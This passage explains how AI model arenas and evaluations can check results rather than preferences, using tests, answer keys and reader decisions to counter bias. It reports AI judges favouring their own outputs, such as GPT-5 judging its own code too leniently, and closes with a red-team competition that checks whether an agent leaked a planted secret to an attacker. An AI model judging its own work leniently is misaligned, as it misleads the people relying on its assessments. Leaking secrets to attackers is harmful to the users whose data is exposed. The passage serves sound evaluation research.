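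The same study also rewrites each complaint in three styles (plain, formal and simple) and averages the decisions. An arena could do the same so that its ranking wouldn't depend on a single rewriting style. This would require more votes, and the average would still leave out anything that all three rewrites had removed.

### Checking results instead of preferences

Blinding matters less when the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. An organizer can run code on test cases or compare a math answer with a key, and the result is the same whether or not the model's name is visible. Roytburg and colleagues used both methods to establish which answers were right before they measured self-preference.

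The organizer has to run the tests, since an AI judge asked to predict their results may be too lenient with its own code, as GPT-5 was in Pombal and colleagues' study. Tests can also catch rewrites that change what the code does. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle code, they ran the old and new versions on the same cases and discarded the 2% that behaved differently. Restyling raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy as a judge from 22.7% to 54.5% when its own program was wrong and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was right, although those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 programs.

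Tests cover only the qualities that someone has thought to check, so a program can pass all of them and still be unreadable. For explanations and advice, an organizer can measure what readers do next. One group could read model A's answer about the rice and another group model B's, and then both could say what they would do with rice left out for six hours. This keeps each answer's style, which counts in the model's favor if it helps people understand. Readers who recognize a model they trust may still follow its advice more readily, so the organizer would have to compare their decisions with what food-safety experts recommend.

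Questions with known answers can also reveal bias in ordinary votes. An arena could mix some into its battles and apply Roytburg and colleagues' control to human voters. If voters chose model A's wrong answers over correct ones more often than they chose other models' equally wrong answers, they would be favoring A for something other than accuracy, possibly its style or reputation. Showing the same wrong answers under different names would help to separate those two causes.

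In a red-team competition, the organizer can plant a secret code and check whether the agent sent it to the attacker. This shows whether an attack succeeded, but it doesn't control how attackers divide their effort among the models.
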